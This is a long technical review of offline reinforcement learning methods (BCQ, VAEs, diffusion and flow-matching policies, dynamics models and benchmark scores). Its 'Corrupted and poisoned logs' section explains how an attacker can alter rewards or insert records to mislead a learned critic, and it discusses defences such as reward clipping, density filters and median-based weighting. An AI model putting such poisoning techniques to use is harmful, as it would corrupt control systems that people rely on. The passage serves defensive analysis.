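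Whether a method appears to improve performance depends on the baseline. In most of the tasks, Qin and colleagues added noise to 20 per cent of the recorded actions, as an operator might do to gather more varied data. On Hopper high, this lowered the recorded policy's return from 2,294 to 1,551. With 9,999 episodes, BCQ reached 1,885, which is better than the noisy data but worse than the noise-free policy already in use. Cloning reached 2,366, because averaging the actions removes much of the noise.

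BCQ did much worse on industrial control than an overly tight constraint could explain. Its returns ranged from −406,571 to −862,628, below the random policy's −317,624 on all nine datasets. On the three high datasets, cloning scored about −220,000, roughly the same as the recorded policies, so a BCQ policy that stayed close to the data should have scored about the same. BCQ failed even with the smallest perturbation bound, 0.05.

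Eight of BCQ's nine returns lie between −406,000 and −412,000. PLAS and MOPO each have four returns in this range. MOPO has no behaviour model and learns from simulated transitions. All three methods may have pushed the controls to the same extreme, in which case the VAE is unlikely to be the only cause. The task also has random outcomes and delayed effects, and BCQ's theorems do not cover random outcomes.

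More data did not reliably improve BCQ's return. On HalfCheetah high, BCQ scored 7,312 with 99 episodes, 8,689 with 999 and 2,976 with 9,999, while behaviour cloning stayed near 9,000. The last result may be due to insufficient training. Every run had 200,000 updates, which at BCQ's original batch size of 100 would cover the largest dataset's ten million transitions only twice.

Weak data can still allow substantial improvement. On HalfCheetah low with 999 episodes, BCQ's return of 3,524 corresponds to a D4RL score of 30.6, compared with 28.0 for cloning. The best method listed for the HalfCheetah low data in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a learned dynamics model and scores 58.5.

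*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark that adds time delays and outside disturbances to small datasets. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) compares seven established methods on it. TD3+BC, which needs no VAE, has the highest total score among them, ahead of the VAE-based MCQ.

### Corrupted and poisoned logs

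The critic can learn from random actions that the robot really performed, because those records are accurate. If a faulty log instead pairs an outcome with an action the robot did not take, the VAE learns to generate that action and the critic assigns it the value of the action the robot took. A behaviour constraint does not prevent this, because it treats every recorded action as supported by the data.

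False rewards leave the VAE unchanged but distort the critic's value estimates. Suppose a state has 1,000 recorded visits, and 20 of them show a bad action worth 0 while the rest show a good one worth 10. The critic minimises squared error, so it learns the average reward for each action. An attacker who changes a single reward from 0 to 300 raises the bad action's average to 15, and the critic then rates it above the good one. If the learner clips rewards to between 0 and 10, even changing all 20 records only makes the two actions tie. Clipping is therefore an effective defence when the true range of rewards is known.

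An attacker who can insert records can add a new action with a high reward. BCQ samples such an action as readily as a rare good one, so increasing the number of candidate actions $n$ makes it more likely to sample a poisoned one. Liu and colleagues' density filter can remove isolated false records, but not ones that the attacker has copied often enough, which may take only ten copies if the filter requires ten visits.

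Robust averages are another possible defence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) weight recorded actions by how consistent they are with the current policy, and pull the actor towards the weighted geometric median. A few extreme values move a median less than a mean. If nine records show an action of 0.5 and one false record shows −1, the mean is 0.35 but the median is 0.5. Chen and colleagues designed the method for conflicting constraints and tested it on D4RL, so its resistance to deliberate poisoning is a conjecture. It would fail if false records were the majority in a state.

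False rewards can go unnoticed because a policy may perform well despite them. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests ATAC, another offline actor-critic method, on Hopper with the true rewards replaced by their negatives, zeros or random numbers. The resulting policies often did significantly better than both the behaviour policy and behaviour cloning. This is probably because Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a pessimistic agent that stays among recorded states also tends to stay upright.

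BCQ should react differently to these changes. With zero rewards, every correct target is zero, so the critic gives no meaningful ranking of the sampled actions and the policy should resemble behaviour cloning. With negated rewards, BCQ should favour the worst of the generated actions. The constraint limits the damage to what those actions can do, which may still be severe if the data include dangerous ones.

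### A diagnostic routine

The first step is to train two baselines, a behaviour-cloning policy and a policy that copies only the best recorded episodes. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) cites evidence that offline reinforcement learning does considerably better on tasks that require joining parts of different episodes, while cloning the best episodes can do better on others. If the system already runs a deterministic policy, that policy should be a baseline too.

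The next step is to run BCQ with $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, which removes the critic's influence. A score well below ordinary cloning points to the VAE, and the sample checks described earlier can show what is wrong. If the score is similar, the user can raise $n$ and $\Phi$ one at a time, retrain, and look for these patterns:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises with $n$ | Rare good actions | Use more samples in training as well as testing |
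| The score rises with $\Phi$, or an unconstrained method does better | Broad data and a constraint that is too tight | Loosen the constraint or train an actor |
| The score falls as $n$ rises | The critic is choosing generator errors or false records | Inspect the records nearest to the chosen actions |
| The score rises during training and then collapses, with actions still close to the data | Overvalued, rarely visited states | Compare Q-values with state density and try a state filter |
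| The score beats the dataset's average return but not cloning | The method has mainly removed noise | Keep the cloned or existing policy |
| The score is the same with zero rewards | The critic adds little, or the rewards carry little information | Check the rewards and whether the data contain better actions |

A single pattern is seldom enough to establish a cause. For example, a score that falls at high $n$ may also come from an undertrained critic. Repeating each run with several seeds helps separate real patterns from chance.

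These comparisons need a simulator or a safe trial. Without one, the user can still monitor several quantities:

- *The largest Q-value.* It should not exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, an estimate of 150 is certainly wrong.
- *The gap between Q-values and recorded discounted returns.* Some gap is expected if the policy has improved, but one that keeps growing while the policy hardly changes suggests that the critic is feeding on its own errors.
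- *The distance from chosen actions to the nearest recorded actions in similar states.* A rising distance means that the constraint is weakening.
- *The share of chosen state-action pairs that pass a density filter.* A low share means that the policy relies on poorly covered data, or that the threshold is too strict.

None of these offline checks is a safe way to pick the best policy. Qin and colleagues tried to rank trained policies on Walker2d with fitted Q evaluation, which learns a new critic for each policy from the fixed data. The average correlation between the estimated and true rankings was −0.005. The policy with the highest estimate averaged 0.09 on a scale from 0 (the worst candidate) to 1 (the best), while a random choice would have averaged 0.43. The highest estimate was probably often an overestimate. Offline checks can justify rejecting a policy, but choosing among those that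 pass still requires a cautious trial in the real system.

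## Choosing between a VAE, another generative model and no behaviour model

Some of the failures described so far come from the VAE itself. Researchers have replaced it with autoregressive models, normalising flows, diffusion models and flow matching, while other methods fit no behaviour model. The newer methods usually score higher, but most also change how the actor or critic learns. Only three of the studies below test a VAE and its replacement in the same algorithm. In the one that published average scores, the VAE scored 1 to 30 points lower, depending on how the algorithm used the model.

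### EMaQ and autoregressive models

An autoregressive model generates an action one coordinate at a time. The version in *EMaQ* divides the range of each coordinate into 40 equal bins. For Hopper, one network picks a bin for the first torque, a second picks a bin for the second torque given the first, and a third picks a bin for the last torque given the first two. The model then draws each torque uniformly from its bin. Since each network is a classifier, it can split its probability between two distant bins and give almost none to the bins between them, which a VAE's continuous decoder cannot do.

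The algorithm takes the best of $N$ samples both in the critic's target and at test time. If the behaviour policy is known and the values are exact, more samples never make the policy worse, and its distance from the best supported policy obeys

$$\|Q^N-Q^*\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\Delta(s,N)$$

where $\Delta(s,N)$ is the average gap in value between the best supported action and the best of $N$ samples. Suppose the best action has a probability of 10 per cent and is worth 1 more than any other. Then $\Delta=0.9^N$, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 35 for ten samples and 0.003 for a hundred.

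In practice, far fewer samples were often enough. On HalfCheetah's random data, picking the best of five random actions raised the return from about 0 to 2,000, a normalised score of about 18. On medium-expert data, scores tended to fall as $N$ grew, which suggests that the selection still favoured actions whose value the critic had overestimated.

The paper's appendix repeats the robot experiments with a VAE of roughly the same size as the original behaviour model. With the VAE, EMaQ scored much lower, usually below BEAR's published results, and no longer improved steadily with $N$. The two behaviour models scored almost the same when they acted on their own, so running BCQ with a single sample, the check suggested in the previous section, would not have revealed the problem.

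The VAE may have been a weak baseline. Its decoder assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1, although actions range only from −1 to 1, and its KL weight is 0.5. If the code sums both terms over their coordinates, this equals $\lambda=1$ in the loss given earlier. That is slightly above 0.92, the value beyond which a collapsed model has a lower loss than one that separates the two drivers. The paper does not present autoregressive models as inherently better, and concludes only that the behaviour model deserves more care.

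BCQ may also benefit from the change. With the autoregressive model, it averaged 54 on D4RL's three kitchen tasks, in which a robot arm completes several chores, compared with its usual published average of 12. Cloning rose only from 38 to 42 between the same two sets of results, so better imitation alone does not explain BCQ's gain. However, the higher BCQ score also came from a different codebase, eight critics and the best of several settings.

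The main drawback is that EMaQ trained more slowly than the methods it competed with, because it generates action coordinates one after another and needs $N$ actions for every target. Even with a better behaviour model, EMaQ scored 0 on the harder navigation tasks, the four medium and large AntMaze mazes.

### Normalising flows and the unbounded latent space

A normalising flow is a network built only from invertible layers. It turns each action into a latent value $z$ of the same dimension and can turn $z$ back into exactly the same action. This gives the model's density without a bound or an encoder:

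$$\log p(a|s)=\log p_Z(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}\right|$$

*Let Offline RL Flow* (Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) replaces the VAE in a latent-space method like PLAS with a normalizing flow. The paper criticises PLAS's use of a normal prior. Because this prior is unbounded, PLAS has to clip $z$, and finding the best limit for a dataset may require trials in the real environment.

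Conservative Normalizing Flows (CNF) adds a tanh layer so that every latent coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and uses a uniform prior over this box. The actor can then use the whole box, because the flow has trained on all of it. The actor learns by weighted regression, in which it tries to reproduce recorded actions, with more weight on those that the critic rates above the actor's own.

CNF averaged 81.9 on the nine robot datasets, against 77.3 for IQL and 57.8 for PLAS. Much of the gap to PLAS comes from two medium-replay datasets on which PLAS scored about 3. Without them, CNF averages 80.9 and PLAS 73.4. CNF also had more tuning. For each robot dataset, Akimov and colleagues trained 50 flows with random settings and kept the one with the highest likelihood on held-out data, while PLAS ran with its recommended settings.

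Their ablations help separate the flow from the bounded latent space:

- With a normal prior and no clipping, the flow did far worse on HalfCheetah, although it fitted the data equally well.
- With a normal prior and clipping, the best limits on Walker2d were 3, 2 and 1 for the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data. At its best limit, the clipped version nearly matched CNF on the medium data.
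- With a VAE in place of the flow, and the rest of the algorithm unchanged, performance on HalfCheetah was close to that of PLAS.

The last result favours the flow, but it covers one robot, and Akimov and colleagues tuned the flow's settings while keeping PLAS's settings for the VAE. A VAE with a bounded prior would be a fairer comparison, but they did not test one.

The bounded box also doesn't stop the actor from choosing actions between modes, which can happen in PLAS too. An invertible network is continuous, so it has to map the connected box onto a connected set of actions, including some between the modes.

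### Diffusion policies

A diffusion model learns to remove noise in small steps. Training adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded action and fits a network to predict that noise from the noisy action, the state and the step number. To generate an action, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise each time. Training raises an ELBO, as in a VAE, but the latent variables are a chain of noisy actions and the encoder is a fixed rule for adding noise, so it cannot collapse as a learned encoder can.

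Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the diffusion model itself as the actor. Their method, Diffusion-QL, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(a_{\text{noisy}},s,i)\|^2\big]-\frac{\eta}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}|Q|}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $i$ is the step number and $a$ in the second term is an action that the model generates. The gradient of $Q$ has to pass back through every denoising step.

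"Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning" first compares the models on 10,000 two-dimensional actions in four tight clusters. The conditional VAE covered all four clusters but also assigned high density to the space between them, and with some random seeds it missed a cluster. BCQ, which uses this VAE, placed most of its actions on the diagonals, where there were no data. A diffusion model with 50 steps reproduced the clusters, and Diffusion-QL found the best one. With only two steps, some actions fell in empty regions.

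Wang and colleagues also give the clearest comparison with a VAE on D4RL. They used each model in three ways on the medium-expert data for the three robots:

| Use of the model | VAE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 79.9 | 85.9 |
| Generator inside BCQ | 105.1 | 106.0 |
| Actor whose weights follow the critic's gradient | 76.6 | 106.9 |

In BCQ, the two models perform almost equally. The VAE does badly when the critic can change the generator's weights, mostly because of Walker2d, where it scored 50.5 with a spread of 38.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's weak modelling of the data. But when Akimov and colleagues ran PLAS, which keeps the VAE's decoder fixed, it averaged 100.4 on the same three datasets. A VAE can evidently support a good policy on these datasets if the critic cannot change its weights.

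Five denoising steps were enough on D4RL, and training with five steps took about as long as training CQL. Sampling an action takes five network evaluations in sequence, while other diffusion policies use up to 100. IDQL, which scores 128 generated actions as BCQ does, uses 640 evaluations per decision. The 128 candidates can be generated in parallel, so the delay depends mainly on the five steps, provided the hardware can handle the batch.

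### Flow matching and Flow Q-learning

Flow matching replaces the noisy chain with a deterministic path. It draws noise $x^0$, takes a recorded action $x^1$ and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and forms the point $x^t=(1-t)x^0+t\,x^1$. A network $v$ learns the direction from noise to action by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|v(t,s,x^t)-(x^1-x^0)\|^2\big]$$

To generate an action, the model starts at a random point and follows $v$ in small steps, usually ten. Repeating these steps lets it separate modes. If each step stretches distances near the midpoint by a factor of 1.5, ten steps stretch them by a factor of 58, which a VAE's decoder would have to do in a single pass.

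Training such a model on Q-values runs into the same difficulty as diffusion, because the gradient has to pass through all ten steps. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid this by training the flow only to clone the data. A second network, $\mu(s,z)$, learns to turn noise into an action in one pass. It minimises

$$-Q\big(s,\mu(s,z)\big)+\alpha\,\|\mu(s,z)-\mu_{\text{flow}}(s,z)\|^2$$

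where $\mu_{\text{flow}}$ is the action that the flow generates from the same noise. Only this second network acts at test time.

The one-pass network has the same form as a VAE's decoder, so the same limit on steepness applies. It is easier to train, though, because the flow supplies the action for each $z$. The squared penalty also favours averages, so in the two-driver example, steering straight into the obstacle is penalised less than always copying the left-hand driver. Flow Q-learning (FQL) therefore still needs a critic that assigns low values to actions in the gap.

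Park and colleagues tested FQL on 73 tasks, 50 of them from the state-based part of OGBench, a newer collection of navigation and manipulation tasks. They tuned each competing method separately and used the same network size for all methods except where noted. FQL averaged 43.8 on the 50 tasks. A version that passed the critic's gradient through the flow averaged 28.6, and one that chose among 32 flow samples averaged 30.2. All three methods clone the data with flow matching, so the gap comes from how they turn the critic's values into a policy. The comparison doesn't measure how much FQL's performance depends on flow matching, and the study has no VAE baseline.

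FQL was only slightly slower than methods with a simple Gaussian actor, in training and at test time. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also aims to generate actions in one pass, but builds the full jump from noise to action by joining shorter jumps. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the critic to steer the flow at test time. *Aligning Flow Map Policies with Optimal Q-Guidance* (2026) starts from a flow trained offline and improves it online.

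### Generating several actions at once

Action chunking makes the behaviour model's task harder. The policy outputs a sequence of $h$ actions and carries it out before looking at the state again. In Q-chunking, the method of *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), the critic also values whole sequences:

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}+\gamma^h Q(s_{t+h},a_{t+h:t+2h})$$

A reward then reaches earlier states $h$ steps at a time. Ordinary multi-step targets do the same, but *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) points out that they are biased because they credit one action with rewards that also depended on later recorded actions. Q-chunking gives the critic those later actions as inputs, which removes the bias in a deterministic environment. If outcomes are random, some bias can remain because the data collectors may have reacted to events in the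 middle of the sequence.

A behaviour model that generates sequences of $h$ actions has to produce $h$ times as many coordinates as one that generates single actions. For a robot with three torques, a sequence of 25 actions has 75 coordinates. Sequences also tend to have more modes than single actions. Q-chunking therefore uses a flow, which *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a velocity field over whole action sequences. In a cube-stacking test, longer sequences generally helped until they reached 25 steps. On a harder version of the test, FQL with ordinary multi-step targets often started well online and then collapsed.

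### Methods without a behaviour model

Several widely used rivals avoid fitting a generator altogether:

- *TD3+BC* adds the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one, $\|\pi(s)-a\|^2$, to the actor's loss. The recorded action takes the place of a model. With two modes, this penalty is lowest at their average.
- *CQL* adds $\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\big)$ to the critic's loss in its simplest form. This lowers the values of proposed actions relative to recorded ones.
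- *IQL* fits a state value $V(s)$ to the recorded Q-values with a lopsided squared error, which counts underestimates $\tau/(1-\tau)$ times as heavily as overestimates. The critic's target is $r+\gamma V(s')$, so it never needs an unrecorded action. The policy then clones recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones.
- *Critic ensembles* train many critics and use the lowest estimate, which tends to be low where the critics disagree.

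IQL's setting $\tau$ controls how much weight rare good actions get in the state-value estimate $V$. If an action worth 10 makes up 5 per cent of the data in some state and the rest are worth 0, $V$ is 0.5 at $\tau=0.5$, 3.2 at 0.9 and 8.4 at 0.99. A high $\tau$ also gives more weight to lucky outcomes.

Taking the lowest estimate from a larger ensemble of critics lowers the value given to unseen actions further. Suppose the critics' estimates for an unseen action average 12 with a standard deviation of 3, and a recorded action is worth 10. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, the lowest of two estimates averages 10.3, which is still above the recorded action's value, while the lowest of ten averages 7.4. In practice the critics share some of their errors, so a larger ensemble helps less than this. Each extra critic also adds computation to training.

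ReBRAC is the strongest of the simple methods in recent comparisons. Bozkurt and colleagues describe it as TD3+BC with a few simple setting changes. In Park and colleagues' tests, it averaged 31.0 on OGBench, compared with 23.4 for IQL and 23.0 for the diffusion-based IDQL. It beat FQL in the giant AntMaze (26 against 9) and on D4RL's simulated-hand tasks (59 against 52), but FQL did much better at moving a ball with a four-legged robot (60 against 0) and arranging two cubes with an arm (29 against 12).

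Park and colleagues attribute FQL's lead on the manipulation tasks to the data having many modes. But a flexible generator is not enough, since the other diffusion and flow methods scored between 2 and 15 on the two-cube tasks.

### Current scores on D4RL and OGBench

Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, collected published scores up to October 2026. The table adds SPOT, the VAE-based method of Wu and colleagues, which used the same nine robot datasets:

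| Method | Behaviour model | Three robots | AntMaze | OGBench | Network evaluations per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | none | 75.3 | 27.3 | – | 1 |
| IQL | none | 77.0 | 63.0 | 23.4 | 1 |
| ReBRAC | none | 88.5 | 76.8 | 31.0 | 1 |
| SPOT | VAE | 85.9 | 59.9 | – | 1 |
| Diffusion-QL | diffusion | 88.0 | 69.6 | – | 5 |
| IDQL | diffusion | 82.1 | 79.1 | 23.0 | 640 |
| QIPO-OT | flow matching | 86.3 | 72.0 | – | a few |
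| FQL | flow matching | – | 84 | 43.8 | 1 |

The D4RL columns mix results from different papers, and the AntMaze column also mixes two releases of the data. On the three robots, the best methods of each kind score within three points of each other, so these datasets are no longer much use for comparing behaviour models. Park and colleagues already considered D4RL saturated in 2025. Scores differ more on AntMaze, but a method with a VAE can still do well there, as Shimizu and colleagues' SCQ did with an average of 79.2. OGBench leaves the most room for improvement, but the table has no VAE result for it.

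VAEs are still in use, and both ACT and MCQ appear in work from 2026. VAEs also have uses that the newer models do not easily take over. Chen and colleagues list multi-task and hierarchical learning, in which a latent value can represent a whole skill. A VAE can compress a long sequence of actions into a few numbers, whereas the latent variable of a normalising flow, or of a standard diffusion or flow-matching model, has as many dimensions as the data.

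### Matching the model to the task

| Model | Sequential steps per action | Density of an action | Between two separate modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | lower bound | fills the gap unless the decoder is steep |
| Autoregressive | one per coordinate | exact for the fitted model, at the resolution of the bins | can leave the gap nearly empty |
| Normalising flow | 1 pass through 4 to 12 invertible layers | exact for the fitted model | leaves a thin bridge |
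| Diffusion | 5 to 100 | lower bound, or a costly calculation | nearly empty with enough steps |
| Flow matching | up to 10, or 1 after distillation | costly calculation | nearly empty with enough steps; distillation can refill it |

If clustering the recorded actions suggests about one mode per state, it is sensible to start with a method that has no behaviour model. ReBRAC, for example, matches the best generative methods on the three robots and needs less compute. If there are several distinct modes, the evidence is strongest for diffusion and flow matching, although most of it comes from small examples or from comparisons that don't include a VAE.

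When actions have many dimensions, methods that follow the critic's gradient, such as SPOT and FQL, scale better than methods that choose among sampled actions, whichever model generates the samples. Autoregressive sampling also gets slower with each added dimension.

If the constraint needs densities, a normalising flow gives them directly. Nahim and colleagues note that getting them from a flow-matching model requires solving a differential equation with an extra term for the change in volume. A VAE gives a lower bound on the density, which was accurate enough for SPOT's gradual penalty, but an on-off penalty needs more accuracy.

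A VAE needs one short training run and can then stay fixed. FQL generates actions with its ten-step flow throughout training, and Diffusion-QL also sends gradients back through its steps. The extra computation is manageable for small action vectors, but it grows when the method generates many candidate actions for each target.

The fastest per-action time that Nahim and colleagues list is 27 milliseconds, for QIPO-OT, which allows about 37 actions a second. That is too slow for controllers that run faster than 50 times a second, for which they recommend flow matching. A distilled flow, a VAE decoder or an ordinary actor needs only a single pass per action. If the behaviour model only constrains training, as in SPOT, its speed doesn't affect the deployed policy.

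Replacing the VAE is unlikely to be the best first step in improving a working BCQ system. In Wang and colleagues' tests, that change alone raised the score by less than one point. Those datasets contained plenty of expert actions, so the change could matter more on data with several strategies and few good examples.

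## Modelling state transitions with a VAE

A VAE can also model what happens after an action, which makes it useful against state shift. A policy that takes only familiar actions can still reach states that are missing from the data, where an action constraint gives it no guidance. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) lists three ways a policy can reach such states: it takes an unfamiliar action, the start state or a random outcome is new, or an outside disturbance moves the agent.

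Even with a large dataset, an agent often starts in a state the dataset doesn't contain. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a million HalfCheetah steps contain only about 1,000 start states, although each of 17 coordinates starts at a random value. Splitting every coordinate's range in half gives 131,072 regions, so the dataset has a start state in fewer than 1 per cent of them.

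### The evidence lower bound for the next state

The bound has the same form as for actions, with the next state as the output and the current state and action as the condition:

$$\log p(s'|s,a)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z|s,a,s')}\big[\log p(s'|s,a,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|s,a,s')\,\|\,p(z|s,a)\big)$$

The prior may depend on $s$ and $a$ or be a standard normal. The model predicts by drawing $z$ from the prior and decoding it. *Beyond OOD State Actions* (2023) uses such a model to estimate how likely a transition is, applying the importance sampling described earlier for actions. DR-SAC uses one to prepare its policy for altered dynamics.

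The usual alternative to a VAE is an ensemble of networks that each output a normal distribution over the next state, with a separate variance for each coordinate. The variance represents randomness in the environment, and disagreement between the networks represents uncertainty due to a lack of data.

Suppose a robot steps on an edge. Half the time its foot holds, and its position and velocity both change by +1. Otherwise it slips, and both change by −1. The best-fitting normal distribution that treats the two changes as independent has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each. In half of its samples, the changes have opposite signs, which never happens. Using an ensemble of such models doesn't help, because with enough data they all learn the same wrong distribution. A VAE can represent the two outcomes with different values of $z$, although its continuous decoder still generates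 some outcomes in between.

The latent variable $z$ can separate the possible outcomes of a transition only if the encoder receives the next state $s'$ during training. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) uses an encoder that receives only $s$ and $a$. Its $z$ therefore carries no information about which outcome occurred, and the decoder learns to predict the average outcome. Such a latent can still be a useful summary of the state and action.

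In the three simulated robots, the same state and action always lead to the same next state, so a latent variable can add little to the prediction. A KL term near zero is therefore not a sign of failure here, although it is in a model of actions.

### Rollouts and the need for a penalty

Most methods with a dynamics model train the policy on rollouts, which are sequences of transitions simulated by the model. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. If the model adds an error of 0.01 per step and existing errors grow by 10 per cent per step, the total is 0.06 after 5 steps, 0.57 after 20 and 11.6 after 50. Longer rollouts are also more likely to contain impossible outcomes. If 8 per cent of a VAE's samples fall between the real outcomes at every step, 34 per cent of five-step rollouts contain at least one such sample.

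The policy makes this worse, because it learns to seek out states that the model wrongly predicts to be good. It exploits errors in the model much as the maximum in Q-learning exploits errors in the critic. MOPO therefore subtracts a penalty $u(s,a)$ from the predicted reward. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, restate its guarantee. If

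$$u(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}\big(T(\cdot|s,a),\hat T(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the real transitions $T$ and the learned ones $\hat T$, then no policy's return in the penalised model exceeds its real return. The best policy in the penalised model is also nearly as good as any policy that incurs little penalty.

This condition is too strict for the simulated robots. Their true next state is a single point, so a prediction spread over a continuous range is at the maximum distance of 1 from it, however accurate the prediction is. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the required penalty would be 100 at every step. Researchers instead use a rough measure of uncertainty with a tuned weight, which doesn't provide the same guarantee.

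### State Deviation Correction

Zhang and colleagues' State Deviation Correction (SDC) avoids long rollouts by predicting one step ahead. It trains the policy to return to familiar states after a small displacement. A CVAE $U$ models the recorded transitions from $s$ to $s'$ without the action, and a Gaussian ensemble $M$ models the dynamics. Even in a deterministic environment, several next states can follow $s$ because the behaviour policy may take different actions, so a generative model is better suited to $U$ than to $M$.

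Each policy update has four steps:

1. Add noise to a recorded state: $\hat s=s+\beta\epsilon$.
2. Feed $\hat s$ to the policy, and use $M$ to predict where its action leads.
3. Use $U$ to generate next states from the original state $s$.
4. Update the policy to raise its Q-value while keeping the two sets of next states close:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\hat s,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)),\,U(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]\le 0.05$$

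For example, if a robot's recorded runs keep to the middle of a corridor, the noise might place it left of centre. The CVAE still generates next states in the middle, so the policy learns to steer right. This addresses state shift. SDC addresses action shift separately, by training its critic with CQL.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a small map with an obstacle. All recorded journeys began at heights up to 0.8, and the test journeys between 0.8 and 0.9. Over five runs, SDC did far better than CQL and BEAR, which mostly followed the recorded behaviour and failed. SDC also failed if the noise was too small to produce unfamiliar states, and did worse if the noise was so large that the displaced agent could not get back in one step.

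On the twelve non-expert robot datasets in D4RL, SDC averaged 60.5 and CQL 52.4. Hopper medium and HalfCheetah medium-expert account for about three-quarters of the gap. The advantage was clearer on a million transitions that mixed expert and random data. The table averages five mixtures, from 50 to 90 per cent random:

| Robot | CQL | SDC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 47.3 | 84.6 |
| Hopper | 109.1 | 111.4 |
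| Walker2d | 57.2 | 63.4 |

None of the ablations isolates the effect of the CVAE. An obvious test would replace its samples with the recorded next state $s'$, which is one draw from the distribution the CVAE estimates. The CVAE can add next states recorded from similar states, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether this helps.

SDC also uses the MMD, so it may share BEAR's weakness on data with separate modes. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that SDC adds another weight to CQL, which makes the combined system hard to tune.

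### DASP: rewarding familiar outcomes

SDC pulls the policy towards the next states that the behaviour policy would have reached. In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026) argue that this is too restrictive, since any state well covered by the data should be acceptable. Their method, Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), gives the actor a bonus for actions that lead to states with high density in the data.

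DASP uses one variational model both to predict the next state and to estimate its density. One encoder, $q_1(z|s')$, receives the next state, and the other, $q_2(z|s,a)$, receives the state and action that led to it. The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_1(z|s')}\big[\log p(s'|z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_2(z|s,a)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_1(z|s')\,\|\,q_2(z|s,a)\big)$$

The last term makes the two encoders' outputs similar, so $q_2$ followed by the decoder can serve as a dynamics model. During policy training, DASP adds noise to a recorded state, predicts the outcome of the policy's action and scores that outcome with the same model. DASP caps the score at a threshold because the density only needs to be high enough, not as high as possible.

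Jiang and colleagues present the objective as a lower bound on the log-density of the next state, but it can exceed the log-density. Suppose $q_1$, $q_2$ and the prior are normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 2, 1 and 0. The objective's two KL terms add up to 1 nat, whereas the ordinary ELBO would subtract 2 nats, the KL divergence between $q_1$ and the prior. If $q_1$ is the exact posterior, the ELBO equals the log-density, so the objective is 1 nat above it.

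Another, more practical weakness of the score is that the model scores a next state it has just predicted, so the reconstruction error should be small whether or not the outcome is familiar. The score then depends mostly on the KL terms, one of which resembles the latent distance in CPQ. As the example of the two drivers showed, that distance can make something between two recorded cases look more familiar than either. The DASP bonus as printed is also the loss itself. Implementations need to add a minus sign, or the actor will seek unfamiliar states.

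DASP averaged 89.0 on the 15 robot datasets, against 70.2 for SDC, and 68.6 on AntMaze, against 48.2. A more direct test of state correction pushes the robots into unfamiliar states with external forces. Jiang and colleagues ran it on policies trained with medium data and compared DASP with SDC, with OSR-10, which relies on a separately trained model, and with RORL, which smooths its value estimates. The table shows scores without a push and with the largest one:

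| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 66.8 → 35.4 | 104.8 → 82.1 | 102.4 → 71.8 | 33% |
| SDC | 47.1 → 34.0 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 81.1 → 65.3 | 22% |
| OSR-10 | 67.1 → 50.8 | 105.5 → 94.7 | 102.0 → 88.6 | 16% |
| DASP | 70.4 → 54.6 | 108.6 → 89.5 | 108.6 → 89.1 | 19% |

All three correction methods lose less than RORL. DASP has the highest score after the push on two robots, but it starts from higher scores, and OSR-10 loses a smaller share of its score on Hopper and Walker2d. The percentages here come from the scores in the table. Jiang and colleagues report losses for DASP that are about two to four points smaller than the losses calculated from their own scores.

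No ablation removes the VAE, but one varies the weight of the bonus on the medium data. DASP averaged 90.8 over the three robots at a weight of 0.01, the lowest tested, and 95.9 with the best weight for each robot. The bonus therefore seems to add about five points to an already strong base algorithm. A weight of 100 lowered the average to 79.3.

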